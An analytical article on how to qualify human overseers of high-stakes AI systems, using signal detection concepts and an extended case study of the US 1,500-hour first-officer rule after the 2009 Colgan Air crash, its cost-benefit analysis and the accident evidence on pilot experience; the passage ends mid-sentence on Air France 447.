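# Qualification requirements for human overseers of high-stakes AI systems

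## What an overseer does, and how a 2009 crash produced the pilot hours rule

Human overseers of an AI system watch it while it runs and correct, override or stop it when it goes wrong. An overseer might be a radiologist who reads brain scans after software has marked the suspicious ones, or an official who confirms or rejects a program's decisions about benefits. Legislators increasingly require human oversight wherever a system's mistake could do serious harm, as the EU did in its AI Act for the systems it classes as high-risk. They usually also require overseers to be competent and trained, but seldom specify how much experience, which certificate or what test would show this.

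A qualification rule is a requirement that a person must meet before doing a job. One of the most disputed examples is the US rule for airline co-pilots (formally, first officers). Since August 2013 they have needed an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Congress ordered the change after a 2009 crash near Buffalo, New York. Whether such rules make people better at catching a machine's errors is an empirical question, and so far there are far more records for studying it in pilots than in AI overseers.

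### Four tasks and two rates

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation has to designate people, train them and give them the means to act. They describe the work as a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes, and the intervention changes what there is to monitor next. To identify the skills the job takes, it helps to separate four tasks: monitoring, noticing an error, judging it and intervening.

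Software that looks for bleeding in head scans is one example, which Gaube and colleagues also use. The radiologist monitors the program by looking at both its marks and the scans themselves, including the unmarked ones. On an unmarked scan, she notices a bright patch and judges that it is a bleed, that the program has missed it, and that the patient is in danger. She then intervenes by changing the report. She can fail at any of these steps and succeed at the rest, and some failures are outside her control. Her experience will not help if the hospital shows her only the marked scans or gives her no authority to change a report.

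The European Data Protection Supervisor calls oversight effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes" (EDPS, 2025). This is the right goal, but it is hard to measure case by case. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) offers a more workable approach. It treats catching inaccurate and unfair outputs as a problem of signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise. Two numbers then describe how well an overseer does this. The detection rate is the share of the machine's errors that she catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly rejects.

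Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and the overseer has a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%. She catches 14 of the errors and misses 6. She also rejects 49 of the 980 correct outputs, so fewer than a quarter of the 63 outputs she rejects are wrong. Whether she reduces the number of errors depends on what replaces the rejected outputs. If she corrects all 14 errors but replaces 14 of the 49 correct outputs with wrong ones, there are still 20 errors.

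An overseer can raise her detection rate simply by becoming more suspicious, but her false alarm rate will rise too. Signal detection theory measures skill separately from suspicion, using a quantity called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). In the simplest version of the theory, d′ is z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For the overseer above, that is 0.52 − (−1.64), or about 2.2. If she kept the same d′ but became suspicious enough to catch 18 of the 20 errors, she would wrongly reject about 184 correct outputs instead of 49. Anyone who scored her on detection alone would conclude that she had improved. A qualification rule is worth having if it raises d′ or moves people to a better balance between the two kinds of mistake, and a study that reports only one of the rates cannot show which has happened.

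As a system makes fewer errors, a larger share of the overseer's rejections are mistaken. If only 2 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, the same overseer catches one or two errors and still rejects about 50 correct outputs. She also spends nearly all her time watching a system that is working properly, and Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring.

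The best-known hazard of the job is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without enough checking. An overseer may approve a wrong answer because the program gave it, or miss a problem because no alarm went off. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out the irony that developers often build these systems to outperform human experts, who then get the job of catching the systems' mistakes. An overseer with strong automation bias will tend to have a low false alarm rate because she rejects few outputs of any kind, so when little goes wrong she is hard to tell apart from a good overseer.

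### Five kinds of qualification rule

Rule-makers have several ways of deciding who may do such work, and each rests on a guess about where skill comes from.

An experience requirement counts hours, years or cases. It makes sense if people who have done the work for longer have met more unusual situations and so handle the next one better. That happens only if unusual situations come up during those hours and people find out when they handled one badly. A reviewer who approves ten thousand loan decisions but never hears which were wrong accumulates hours without learning from her mistakes.

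A credential requirement, such as a degree or a professional licence, leaves it to the issuing school or board to judge whether someone is qualified. It assumes that broad training carries over to the narrower job of overseeing an AI system. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), organisations typically give oversight either to domain experts, who can tell whether an output is right, or to people trained specifically to detect AI failures. A medical licence is good evidence that someone can read a scan, but weaker evidence that they will notice when a program has misread one.

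A course requirement assumes that instructors can identify the skill and teach it directly. In its weakest form, it also assumes that attending the lessons is enough. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* draws on research in which the benefits of training overseers look inconsistent. Rules that require experience, credentials or courses are all input requirements, because they are based on what a person has been through.

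A rule-maker who requires a proficiency test doesn't need a theory of where skill comes from. An examiner has the candidate find planted errors in a batch of outputs, or recover a simulated airplane from a stall, and measures the result. But the rule-maker is still guessing that people perform about as well on duty, when they are tired and nobody has warned them, as they do during the test.

A recency requirement obliges people to use a skill, or pass a test of it, within a set period. The rationale is that skills fade without use. This seems especially relevant to oversight, because overseers get little practice at stepping in when a machine seldom fails.

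Input requirements are attractive because an inspector can check them from a file. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe the same tension for oversight as a whole, between simple checklists that may not work and empirical tests that take a lot of resources. In practice, regulators combine different kinds of requirement. The airline transport pilot certificate requires hours, a course, a written test and a flight test, although the public argument has been almost entirely about the hours.

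### Why pilots, and where the comparison strains

Airline pilots spend much of a flight supervising automation. *Colgan Air Flight 3407, N200WQ*, a case study of the Buffalo crash by the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes how two pilots divide the work. The pilot flying is responsible for controlling the aircraft, even when the autopilot is on. The pilot monitoring must watch the airplane's flight path and energy at all times, point out any deviation and step in if necessary. The pilot monitoring's duties are close to those of an AI overseer. Airlines keep records of hours and failed checks, and investigators reconstruct accidents second by second. The hours rule took effect on a known date, so researchers can compare pilots from before and after.

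The comparison between pilots and AI overseers is imperfect in several ways. An airliner has two pilots, and the one who monitors is watching a colleague as well as a machine, and may find it awkward to correct a superior. Flying is also partly a physical skill, so some of what a pilot learns over 1,500 hours has no equivalent that would help a person who reviews credit decisions. Finally, an hours requirement in aviation adds to a mature training system with simulators, standard callouts and regular checks, whereas in a hospital or a welfare office it might be the only safeguard.

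Pilots and AI overseers also get different feedback. A pilot who mishandles an approach usually finds out within seconds. Gaube and colleagues point out that the signs of a failing AI system may be probabilistic, drift over time or show up only in aggregate. If experience teaches pilots little about monitoring despite such quick feedback, it would be surprising if it taught AI overseers more. If experience does help pilots, we can be less confident that the same holds for AI overseers.

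### Flight 3407

On the night of February 12, 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 from Newark crashed into a house about five nautical miles from Buffalo's airport, killing all 49 people aboard and one person on the ground. The plane was a twin-propeller Bombardier Q400, and Colgan was a regional airline that flew short routes under Continental's name. The fullest account of the crash is *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States but cannot make rules.

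The trouble began when the pilots set a landing speed that did not match the airplane's icing setting. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and the flow over it breaks up. Ice can make this happen at a higher speed, so the Q400 has a switch that raises the speed at which the stall warning comes on by about 15 knots. The captain had correctly set the switch during the climb. The first officer then requested landing data from a computer service but left out the keyword for icing, so the service returned a reference speed of 118 knots, which was correct without icing, instead of 138. She read it to the captain, who did not question it. Neither pilot noticed that the speed they had just set was below the speed at which the stall warning would come on.

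Below 10,000 feet, airline crews may talk only about the flight, a rule pilots call the sterile cockpit. These two pilots chatted anyway, partly about how little ice the first officer had seen before joining the company. The NTSB concluded that the conversation delayed their checklists and created an environment that "impeded timely error detection."

At 2,300 feet the captain, who was flying, brought the engines nearly to idle to slow down. The autopilot had been on for most of the flight, and as the speed fell it could hold altitude only by raising the nose. The Q400 has no automatic throttle, so the crew had to add power themselves. For 18 seconds a red and black bar climbed the airspeed display towards the current speed. Neither pilot remarked on the bar, or on the nose rising from 3 degrees to 9 and the speed digits turning red.

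Then the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, went off, and the autopilot disconnected as designed. The airplane was flying at 131 knots and was not close to stalling. The icing switch had given the crew a margin of at least 20 knots, several times the usual one. They needed to lower the nose and apply full power, which the NTSB's simulator trials showed took no exceptional skill. Instead, the captain pulled the column back with 37 pounds of force, which stalled the wing, and added only part of the available power. The stick pusher then drove the nose down three times to break the stall, and each time he pulled against it, finally with 160 pounds. The first officer retracted the flaps without being asked, which reduced the lift, and did not call out the stall or the insufficient power. The airplane hit the ground about 27 seconds after the warning.

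All four of the overseer's tasks failed, one after another, within 45 seconds. The causes differed, which affects what a qualification rule could fix. The first officer was looking elsewhere during the crucial 18 seconds because she was lowering the landing gear, changing a radio frequency and moving the flaps, as her role required. The NTSB could not determine why the captain missed the signs. It judged that his reaction to the warning contradicted his training and fitted "startle and confusion".

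The training included a proficiency test of the skill that failed, and the captain had passed it. Both pilots had practised recovering from an approaching stall several times at Colgan, with no recorded deficiencies. But during practice they knew the stall was coming, and the autopilot did not disconnect at the same moment, so the test left out surprise. It also rewarded the wrong response. According to the FAA, the standard at the time was to apply maximum power and hold altitude to within about 100 feet, which gave pilots little encouragement to push the nose down. After the crash, the agency made lowering the nose the first step.

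Not long afterwards, a second Colgan crew, on approach to Burlington, Vermont, also lost track of the icing switch and let the speed fall until the stick shaker went off. That captain pushed the control column forward, applied full power and landed safely. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that missing the cues was an ordinary failure at Colgan, that the airline's procedures did little to prevent it, and that the response of the captain in the fatal crash was unusual.

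His record helps explain it. He had failed FAA flight tests in 1991, 2002, 2004 and 2007, passing each on a later attempt. When he applied to Colgan in 2005, he disclosed only the first failure. As a Colgan first officer, he had to repeat part of one check in 2005 and failed others in 2006 and 2007. The NTSB concluded that he had never built a good foundation in flying by instruments, and that nobody had identified the weakness and dealt with it. The first officer's record was much better. She had failed one test, for her instructor's certificate, and passed it five days later. Captains who had flown with her thought well of her.

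Both pilots were probably tired. The captain had no proper place to sleep near Newark. A colleague saw him asleep in the crew room that morning, and he had logged into a company computer at 3:10 a.m. The first officer had travelled overnight from Seattle on two cargo flights. The NTSB judged that fatigue had likely impaired them but that nobody could determine how much. Its chairman, Deborah Hersman, wanted to list fatigue as a contributing factor but lost the vote two to one.

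### How many hours the pilots had

The captain reported 618 flight hours when he applied to Colgan, just above the airline's minimum of 600. By the night of the crash he had 3,379.

Accounts of the first officer's experience conflict. On the cockpit recording, she said she had flown 1,600 hours before joining Colgan, and journalists have repeated that figure, including at the aviation news service The Air Current. The NTSB gives 1,470 hours before Colgan hired her in January 2008 and 2,244 at the crash. The NTSB's figure is more reliable because it matches her other records. She had no turbine experience when she joined and logged 774 turbine hours at Colgan, which added to 1,470 makes 2,244. The difference has some symbolic importance because it puts her 30 hours below the later 1,500-hour threshold when she was hired, instead of 100 above it.

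The kind of flying she had done is more telling than her total hours. She had earned most of those hours as a flight instructor in Arizona. Only 6 of the 1,470 were in actual instrument conditions, where a pilot cannot see outside and must rely on the gauges, and she told the captain that before joining Colgan she had "never seen icing conditions". An hours requirement counts an hour in clear weather over Phoenix the same as an hour in cloud over Lake Erie in February.

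At the time of the crash, both pilots had well over 1,500 hours. The NTSB made 25 new recommendations to the FAA, none of which concerned total flight time. It asked for low-speed alarms, procedures that promote monitoring, stall training that takes pilots by surprise, leadership courses for new captains, detailed training records, measures against fatigue among commuting pilots, better weather documents and a ban on personal electronic devices in the cockpit. The board also repeated three older recommendations. Two were about pilots who fail tests, and the third was that every pilot training programme should teach monitoring and have pilots demonstrate it.

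That last request had a long history. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), the letter that presented all this to the FAA, cited the board's 1994 study of 37 major accidents involving flight crews, which found inadequate monitoring or cross-checking in 31 of them. The letter also reported that Colgan's director of flight standards did not expect pilots to call out an approaching altitude until the automatic alert had sounded. Crews who work that way may stop watching and wait for the alert, which is meant to be a backup. This is a form of automation bias in which people take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. To address it, the investigators recommended practice at monitoring, along with better procedures and alarms.

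### The 2010 law and the 2013 rule

The FAA began asking for comments on first officers' qualifications in February 2010 and set up a committee of industry experts in July. On August 1, a month before the committee reported, and after a campaign by the victims' families, President Obama signed Congress' *Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010* (Public Law 111-216). Much of the law followed the NTSB's advice on matters such as records, fatigue and stall training, but the number of flight hours it required did not.

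Two sections concern qualifications. Under section 216, every pilot in an airline crew had to hold an airline transport pilot certificate by August 2, 2013, whether or not the FAA had written a rule by then. Captains already needed the certificate, but first officers had needed only a commercial certificate with an instrument rating, which a student at an approved school could get with as few as 190 hours, according to The Air Current. Section 216 also required airlines to screen applicants for skill and aptitude before hiring them.

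Section 217 required the certificate's holder to be able to work in a crew, in bad weather and at high altitude, and to meet the highest professional standards. Congress set the minimum at 1,500 hours, the existing figure for the certificate, and added that the total should include enough hours in difficult conditions. It also allowed for the possibility that hours were not the best measure. The FAA could credit academic courses towards the 1,500 hours if it determined that a course would enhance safety more than requiring the full hours would.

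That autumn, Werfelman (2010) reported in *Counting the Hours* that some specialists also thought requiring 1,500 hours might not improve safety as significantly as the law's backers expected.

The FAA set out the details in *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (July 2013). It used its discretion to create a restricted certificate, which lets its holder serve as first officer, but not captain, with fewer hours or at a younger age.

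| Route to the first officer's seat | Minimum age | Minimum flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full certificate | 23 | 1,500 |
| Restricted certificate, no qualifying training or degree | 21 | 1,500 |
| Restricted certificate, two-year aviation degree | 21 | 1,250 |
| Restricted certificate, four-year aviation degree | 21 | 1,000 |
| Restricted certificate, military training | 21 | 750 |

The Air Current swaps the figures for the two degrees, apparently by mistake. In the table, a four-year aviation degree counts for 500 hours and military flight training for 750, so some kinds of training can replace up to half of the 1,500 hours the rule is known for.

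The rule's other provisions get less attention. Since August 2014, candidates for the certificate have had to complete a course before taking the written test, with 30 hours of classroom teaching and 10 hours in simulation devices. The FAA drew on NTSB recommendations for the course's contents, which include stall recovery and flight in ice. The FAA also used the course to address section 217's requirement for hours in difficult conditions, and did not require pilots to log a set number of hours in ice or storms. Candidates need at least 50 hours in multi-engine airplanes. A first officer must hold a type rating, which is a qualification for the specific model of aircraft. To become an airline captain, a pilot needs 1,000 hours in airline operations, mostly as a first officer, though some military and charter time can count.

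The captain of flight 3407 would have met these standards on the night of the crash. He had the certificate, the type rating and, judging by his records, at least 1,700 hours as a first officer at Colgan. The first officer had enough hours and was old enough, but she would have needed the certificate and a fuller type rating than the one she held.

The better argument for the rule concerns 2005, when Colgan hired the captain, who then had 618 flight hours. Under the present rule, the airline could not have hired him until he had flown another 882, perhaps as an instructor. Teaching instrument flying to beginners might have given him the foundation he lacked, or revealed that he lacked it. But he went on to fly more than 2,700 hours at Colgan and still failed checks during that time, so it is hard to be confident that 882 hours in light airplanes would have corrected his weaknesses.

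## What accidents show about experience requirements

When the FAA wrote the 2013 rule, it had to estimate what each part would cost and how much harm from accidents it would prevent. Congress had dictated one part, the requirement that first officers hold an airline transport pilot certificate. The FAA estimated that this part would cost $6,374.4 million over 20 years and listed its benefits as "No Identifiable Accident Benefits". The estimated benefits compared much better with the costs for the training that the agency had designed itself.

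| Part of the rule | Cost over 20 years | Safety benefit over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for first officers, as Congress required it | $6,374.4 million | None identified |
| Credits for degrees and military training, and a lower minimum age | Saves $2,309.3 million | None claimed |
| New training course and type rating | $312.7 million | $576.8 million |

The flight hours account for nearly all of the $6.4 billion cost, with only $29.9 million going to the certificate's written and flight tests. Critics have relied on this comparison ever since. American Action Forum's *Flight Hours Rule Fails to Address Safety*, by a consultant who worked with the regional carrier Mesa Airlines, treats an earlier version of the figures as close to decisive. The figures count heavily against the requirement, but how heavily depends on how the FAA arrived at its estimate of zero benefit.

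### How the FAA scored past accidents

The FAA's accident investigation office identified accidents from fiscal years 2001 to 2010 that the new requirements might have prevented. It found 31 at airlines and 27 at commuter and charter operators, which together killed 99 people. Analysts then gave each accident an effectiveness score, their estimate of how far the requirements would have reduced its likelihood. They gave no score above 0.9 because they could not be certain that any measure would remove all the risk. To estimate the benefits in dollars, the FAA multiplied the cost of the deaths, injuries and lost aircraft in each accident by its score. It valued a life at $8.86 million in 2010 and more in later years. At the 2010 value, ten deaths in an accident that scored 0.5 would add about $44 million to the benefits.

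Most of the airline accidents scored low or low to moderate. The FAA's 2012 analysis rated the Colgan crash at about 35%, according to The Air Current. Only three accidents received a high score, which meant an expected reduction of 75%.

Those scores are for the whole package. When the FAA assessed the 1,500-hour requirement separately, it found very little benefit. Every captain already needed 1,500 hours, and in 24 of the 31 airline accidents the first officer had that many too, so the requirement would not have disqualified either pilot. In the other seven, the analysts traced the causes to weaknesses that the course and the type rating would address, so they credited the benefit to those two requirements. If they had credited it all to the certificate instead, the benefit would have been $16 million, about 0.25% of the certificate's cost.

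The analysts could reasonably have credited those seven accidents differently. In the three high-scoring accidents, neither pilot met the new minimum experience for the position, and the accident office concluded that more experience would have affected the outcome. The Air Current also reports that the extra flight experience might have cut the likelihood of four accidents in the 2012 analysis by about 55%. So the FAA's own specialists thought that experience would sometimes have helped. The agency had little reason to argue this, because the statutory requirement would take effect whatever its benefits. The agency's own training requirements, however, passed the test for airlines by only $12.1 million. If the $16 million was calculated on the same basis, crediting it to the hours requirement instead would have made them fail.

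The method also has flaws unrelated to how it assigns credit. It values an accident by how many people happened to die. The four accidents that scored about 55% killed two people in total, so they added almost nothing to the estimated benefit, although preventing the same mistakes in a full airplane would have been valued at hundreds of millions of dollars. Because the analysts started from accidents, they also could not count a pilot whose early experience would have stopped a bad situation from developing, or a weak pilot who would have given up flying before reaching 1,500 hours.

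Even under a more generous method, preventing regional crashes alone would not justify the requirement's cost. After the credits, the net cost is about $4,065 million. At $8.86 million a life, the requirement would need to save about 460 people over 20 years to cover that cost through lives alone, or somewhat fewer as the value of a life rises. The four regional crashes that supporters of the law cite most often killed about 115 people in a decade, so preventing every crash of that kind would save about 230 people in 20 years, half the number needed. To justify the cost, the hours requirement would have to explain a good part of the much larger fall in deaths across the whole airline industry, as the pilots' union argues it does.

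### The 99.8% fall in deaths

*How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety* (Perkinson, 2026), written for the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), counts nearly 1,100 deaths in US airline accidents in the 20 years before the law that led to the rule, and reports that the fatality rate fell 99.8% between 2010 and 2024. ALPA is a union whose members have an economic interest in the rule. In 2022 it also used the accident record to oppose an exemption that the regional carrier Republic Airways had requested, the Flight Safety Foundation reported.

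Requiring more flight experience plausibly made regional airlines safer. Before 2010, they commonly hired first officers with as few as 250 hours. In less than five years, four regional flights had fatal crashes after their crews departed from standard procedures, and Colgan's crew also failed to monitor the airplane. Congress then stopped airlines from hiring first officers with so little experience, and deaths almost stopped even as traffic grew. ALPA can fairly ask its opponents to explain that decline.

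The 99.8% fall corresponds to two passenger deaths in 14 years, compared with an earlier total of nearly 1,100. One passenger died in 2018 when an engine broke apart on a Southwest Airlines jet, and the other in 2019 when a PenAir turboprop ran off the end of the runway at Unalaska, Alaska. The earlier total includes several crashes of large jets. Four of them killed 560 people, about half the total: USAir 427 in 1994 (a jammed rudder), ValuJet 592 in 1996 (a fire in the cargo hold), TWA 800 in 1996 (an exploding fuel tank) and Alaska 261 in 2000 (a worn-out screw in the tail). More hours for first officers would not have prevented any of these four crashes, so at least half the fall must have had other causes.

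The dates are also a problem for the union's argument. The union counts from the 2010 law, but first officers did not need the certificate until August 2013. No passenger died in a crash of a US airline between the Colgan accident in February 2009 and August 2013. Some airlines may have raised their hiring standards in anticipation, but for most of those four and a half years they could still legally hire first officers with 250 flight hours.

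Deaths were also falling long before the law. In 1998 the airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which looked for the precursors of accidents in safety data and agreed on remedies, mostly without new regulation. AVweb's *Making GA Safety Policy* credits the team with a large reduction in accidents over the next ten years, and the FAA says fatality risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Regional airlines freely hired low-hour pilots during that period. Comparing all the years before 2010 with all the years after it therefore also credits the hours rule with the decline that was already under way.

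Other reforms came in the same years, so a fall in total deaths cannot show how much each one contributed. AOPA, an association of private pilots and aircraft owners, quoted the FAA's sequence of rules: one against pilot fatigue in December 2011, the qualification rule in July 2013 and a new training rule that November. The training rule, *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), requires airlines to train pilots in recovering from stalls and upsets, flying by hand and monitoring, the same skills that failed at Buffalo. The 2010 law also led to a shared database of pilots' training records and to formal safety management systems at airlines. ALPA itself, in its comments on Republic's request, called the certification rules the major part of a package whose parts work together.

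The union's figure leaves out cargo flights, which the rule also covers. In February 2019 an Atlas Air cargo jet dived into a bay in Texas, killing the three people aboard. The NTSB found that the first officer, who had about 5,000 flight hours, had reacted wrongly when the airplane unexpectedly switched into the mode for abandoning a landing. Like the Colgan captain, he had a history of failed checks and had concealed part of it from his employer.

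### The accidents of 2025

Perkinson allows for "two accidents in 2025" without naming them. They are very different cases.

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter collided with American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet, near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision to failures in airspace design, oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army. In its summary of the final report, the NTSB (2026) lists the airline crew's qualifications among the factors that did not contribute to the accident, and notes that both pilots met the federal requirements.

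Counting the 64 people aboard the airliner that collided over the Potomac reduces the fall in yearly deaths since 2010 from 99.8% to roughly 92%. This doesn't mean the hours rule has become less effective, since its effect on pilots is the same as before. By the same reasoning, the absence of fuel tank explosions since 2010 is not evidence that the rule works.

The pilots may have contributed to the second accident. On February 17, 2025, a jet of Endeavor Air, a regional airline that flies for Delta, landed hard at Toronto, lost a wing and came to rest upside down. Everyone aboard survived. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation A25O0021 preliminary report* records that the first officer was flying and the captain was monitoring. Walsh's *Pilot Actions May Have Contributed To Endeavor Air CRJ-900 Crash* reports that the first officer had 1,422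 flight hours, 419 of them on that model. If all the first officer's flying since joining Endeavor in January 2024 was on that model, the first officer started there with about 1,000 hours, the minimum for a restricted certificate with a four-year degree.

It is too early to blame the Toronto Endeavor Air crash on the FAA letting some pilots qualify with less experience, or to cite it as evidence against the experience rule because the crew met the rule and still crashed. AirlineGeeks' *Investigators Provide Update on Toronto Endeavor Air Crash* (2026) reports that, a year after the crash, investigators had reviewed data from the flight recorders, weather systems and airport video but had not completed their analysis or drafted their report.

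### Airlines that start first officers at 200 hours

Most of the world does not follow the American rule. In Europe a new first officer can begin with about 200 hours, usually after a full-time course aimed at airline work. An international standard also allows a multi-crew pilot licence, which requires at least 240 hours of training, much of it in simulators, and qualifies its holder to fly only as part of a crew.

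In 2012 the FAA asked whether it should adopt something similar. The airlines' international association and Boeing spoke well of the graduates, but Embry-Riddle, a large aviation university, thought there was too little data on their performance. The FAA agreed that the evidence was limited and only suggested that an industry group study the idea.

Low-hour first officers are hard to find in Europe's accident record, where they should have shown up by now if they were a great danger. The two deadliest crashes of European Union passenger airlines since 2010 involved a Swiftair jet in Mali in 2014, whose pilots each had more than 7,000 hours, and a Germanwings jet in 2015, which the co-pilot deliberately flew into a mountain. The clearest counterexample is the much smaller crash of a commuter turboprop in fog at Cork, Ireland, which killed six people in 2011. Irish investigators criticised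 the operator for pairing a newly promoted captain with an inexperienced co-pilot.

This comparison shows that an airline industry can have very few fatal crashes without a 1,500-hour requirement. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if the United States dropped its own, because European cadets differ from low-hour American pilots of 2005 in much more than hours. The cadets go through selection and then a structured course, and they fly with different captains, in different aircraft and from different airports.

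### How much a clean record proves

Supporters of the 1,500-hour rule usually point to four regional airline crashes: Pinnacle and Corporate Airlines in October 2004, Comair in 2006 and Colgan in 2009. In all but the Pinnacle crash, both pilots had well over 1,500 hours. The Pinnacle first officer had 761 hours, but the captain had almost 7,000 and had taken a jet without passengers up to 41,000 feet for fun.

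Four crashes in ten years is an average of 0.4 a year. If crashes happen independently at a steady average rate r, the chance of none in t years is e^(−rt). With no change in risk, regional airlines would have a 13.5% chance of going five years without such a crash (e^−2) and a 1.8% chance of going ten years (e^−4). Five years without a crash would therefore have been weak evidence of improvement. But US regional airlines went more than ten years without a fatal accident between Colgan and Unalaska, and that is hard to attribute to luck.

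Chance could explain the decade without crashes somewhat more easily than the 1.8% suggests. The average of 0.4 a year comes from only four crashes, which are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 1 a year. At 0.2 a year, a decade without crashes would have a 13.5% chance. Another calculation avoids assuming the earlier rate. If four crashes were spread at random over two equal decades, the chance of all four falling in the first would be one in 16, or about 6%. Even this slightly overstates the evidence that the rate fell, because Congress acted just after a cluster of crashes, and an unusually bad run tends to be followed by a better one whatever anybody does.

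The choice of crashes also affects the result. American Action Forum counts six fatal regional crashes in the decade, adding two, in 2003 and 2005, that followed mechanical failures. At an average of 0.6 a year, the chance of a decade without a fatal crash is only 0.25%. But poor maintenance caused the two extra crashes, so an absence of similar crashes later would be good evidence of better maintenance rather than of any effect from pilots' hours.

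Something probably did improve, but the record is little help in choosing between explanations. Suppose the other reforms together halved the risk, from 0.4 crashes a year to 0.2, and we want to know whether the hours rule cut it by a further quarter, to 0.15. A decade without a crash has a 13.5% chance if the hours rule did nothing and a 22.3% chance if it worked. Someone who was initially 50% confident that the rule worked should be about 62% confident after those ten years. Even this small shift assumes that we already know what the other reforms achieved.

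More decades of data would help, but airlines will keep changing their training and equipment, so the comparison will always be confounded. Researchers studying experience have had to compare pilots with one another instead.

### The pilots who did not crash

Boss, Depperschmidt and colleagues, in *Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents*, studied the crews in 50 major accidents between 1991 and 2010, nearly all the airline accidents for which the NTSB had adopted a full report or brief. Of the first officers, 96% had at least 2,000 hours. Only two had fewer than 1,500, and the NTSB did not cite the pilots' performance in either of those accidents. Opponents of the rule can cite this as evidence that it excludes pilots who were rarely in the cockpit when a major accident happened.

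However, such pilots may hardly ever have been in the cockpit. Two of the 50 first officers, or 4%, had fewer than 1,500 hours. If pilots with that little experience did 4% of all first officers' flying, their risk was average. If they did 1%, they were about four times as likely as others to be in a major accident, and if they did 10%, they were less than half as likely. Boss and colleagues did not know how much of the flying these pilots did. They compared accidents in which the NTSB blamed the pilots with accidents in which it did not, so every pilot in the study had been in an accident.

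Another finding raises the same difficulty. Between 1991 and 2000, 10% of the first officers in these accidents lacked the airline transport pilot certificate, compared with 47% between 2001 and 2010, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). But regional airlines grew quickly in those years and hired many pilots without the certificate, so the increase may not mean that such pilots were more likely to have accidents.

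A rough correction is possible for the certificate, though not for the hours. The FAA used a 2010 industry survey in which 85% of first officers at regional airlines and 15% at major and cargo airlines lacked the certificate. According to American Action Forum, regional airlines operated roughly half of all flights. On those figures, about half of all flights had a first officer without the certificate, compared with 47% of the major accidents. The estimate is crude because the survey describes one year while the accidents cover ten, and small cargo and charter operators make the comparison harder. Still, it does not suggest that first officers without the certificate had more than their share of accidents.

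A cohort study deals with the problem by following a group of pilots for years and counting both their crashes and the hours they fly without one. *Age, Flight Experience, and Risk of Crash Involvement* (Li, Baker and colleagues, 2003) followed 3,306 commuter and air taxi pilots who were aged 45 to 54 in 1987. Over the next ten years, these pilots flew 12.9 million hours and had 66 crashes, or 5.1 per million hours. After adjustment for age, pilots who started the study with 5,000 to 9,999 flight hours had a 57% lower risk of crashing than those with fewer, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 79%. The advantage levelled off beyond 10,000 hours.

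This is the best accident evidence in favour of experience, and people who dismiss the hours rule tend to overlook it. But the less experienced group includes everyone under 5,000 hours, so the study cannot show whether a pilot with 1,500 is any safer than one with 500. A 1,500-hour threshold would capture some of the benefit if it comes early, but would miss it if it comes mostly between 3,000 and 7,000 hours. The pilots were also middle-aged. Someone with fewer than 5,000 hours at 50 may have started late or flown on and off, and could differ from a busy career pilot in ways unrelated to learning.

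*Pilot Error in Air Carrier Accidents* (Li, Grabowski and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 558 US airline accidents from 1983 to 2002. It found no significant link between a captain's total flight time and either the share of accidents involving pilot error (p = 0.19) or the type of error. Inattentiveness was the most common type, at 26% of all errors. The study had no beginners for comparison, since even the least experienced quarter of captains had between 1,700 and 8,000 hours.

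The 2006 study measured the proportion of accidents that involved an error, which can stay the same while the risk changes. If less experienced captains had twice as many accidents of every kind, that proportion would be identical. The researchers acknowledged that they could not work out how often pilots make errors without a representative record of ordinary flights. They also suggested that differences between working pilots might be hard to find because of a "safe worker effect", in which airlines test pilots repeatedly and remove many of the weaker ones, so those who remain at any age are a selected group. If that explanation is right, regular testing may produce safety that people attribute to experience.

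Even basic records are often incomplete. In *The Relationship between Part 121 Pilots' Age and Accident Rates*, Gallo and Clauter gathered 267 airline accidents related to pilot error from 1998 to 2011, but had to drop 97 because the pilot's age or flight hours were missing. Anyone who studies AI overseers through incident reports will have the same trouble. Even complete reports would not be enough to show whether experience helps. A hospital might record every bleed that both its software and its radiologists missed, along with each radiologist's years of practice, but it would also need to know how many scans each radiologist had reviewed and how many of the software's errors they had caught.

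### Air France 447 and Asiana 214

Two other crashes come up whenever people discuss pilots and automation. Both crews had far more experience than any rule requires.

Air France 447 was an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on June 1, 2009, with 228 people aboard. The captain had about 11,000 flight hours and the two co-pilots about 6,500 and 2,900. The captain was resting when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected, as designed, and the co-pilots had to fly by hand at 35,000 feet. They needed to hold the nose angle and engine power at known settings until the speed readings came back, less than a minute later. Instead, the less experienced co-pilot, who was flying, pulled the nose up, and the airplane climbed until it stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned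 it.

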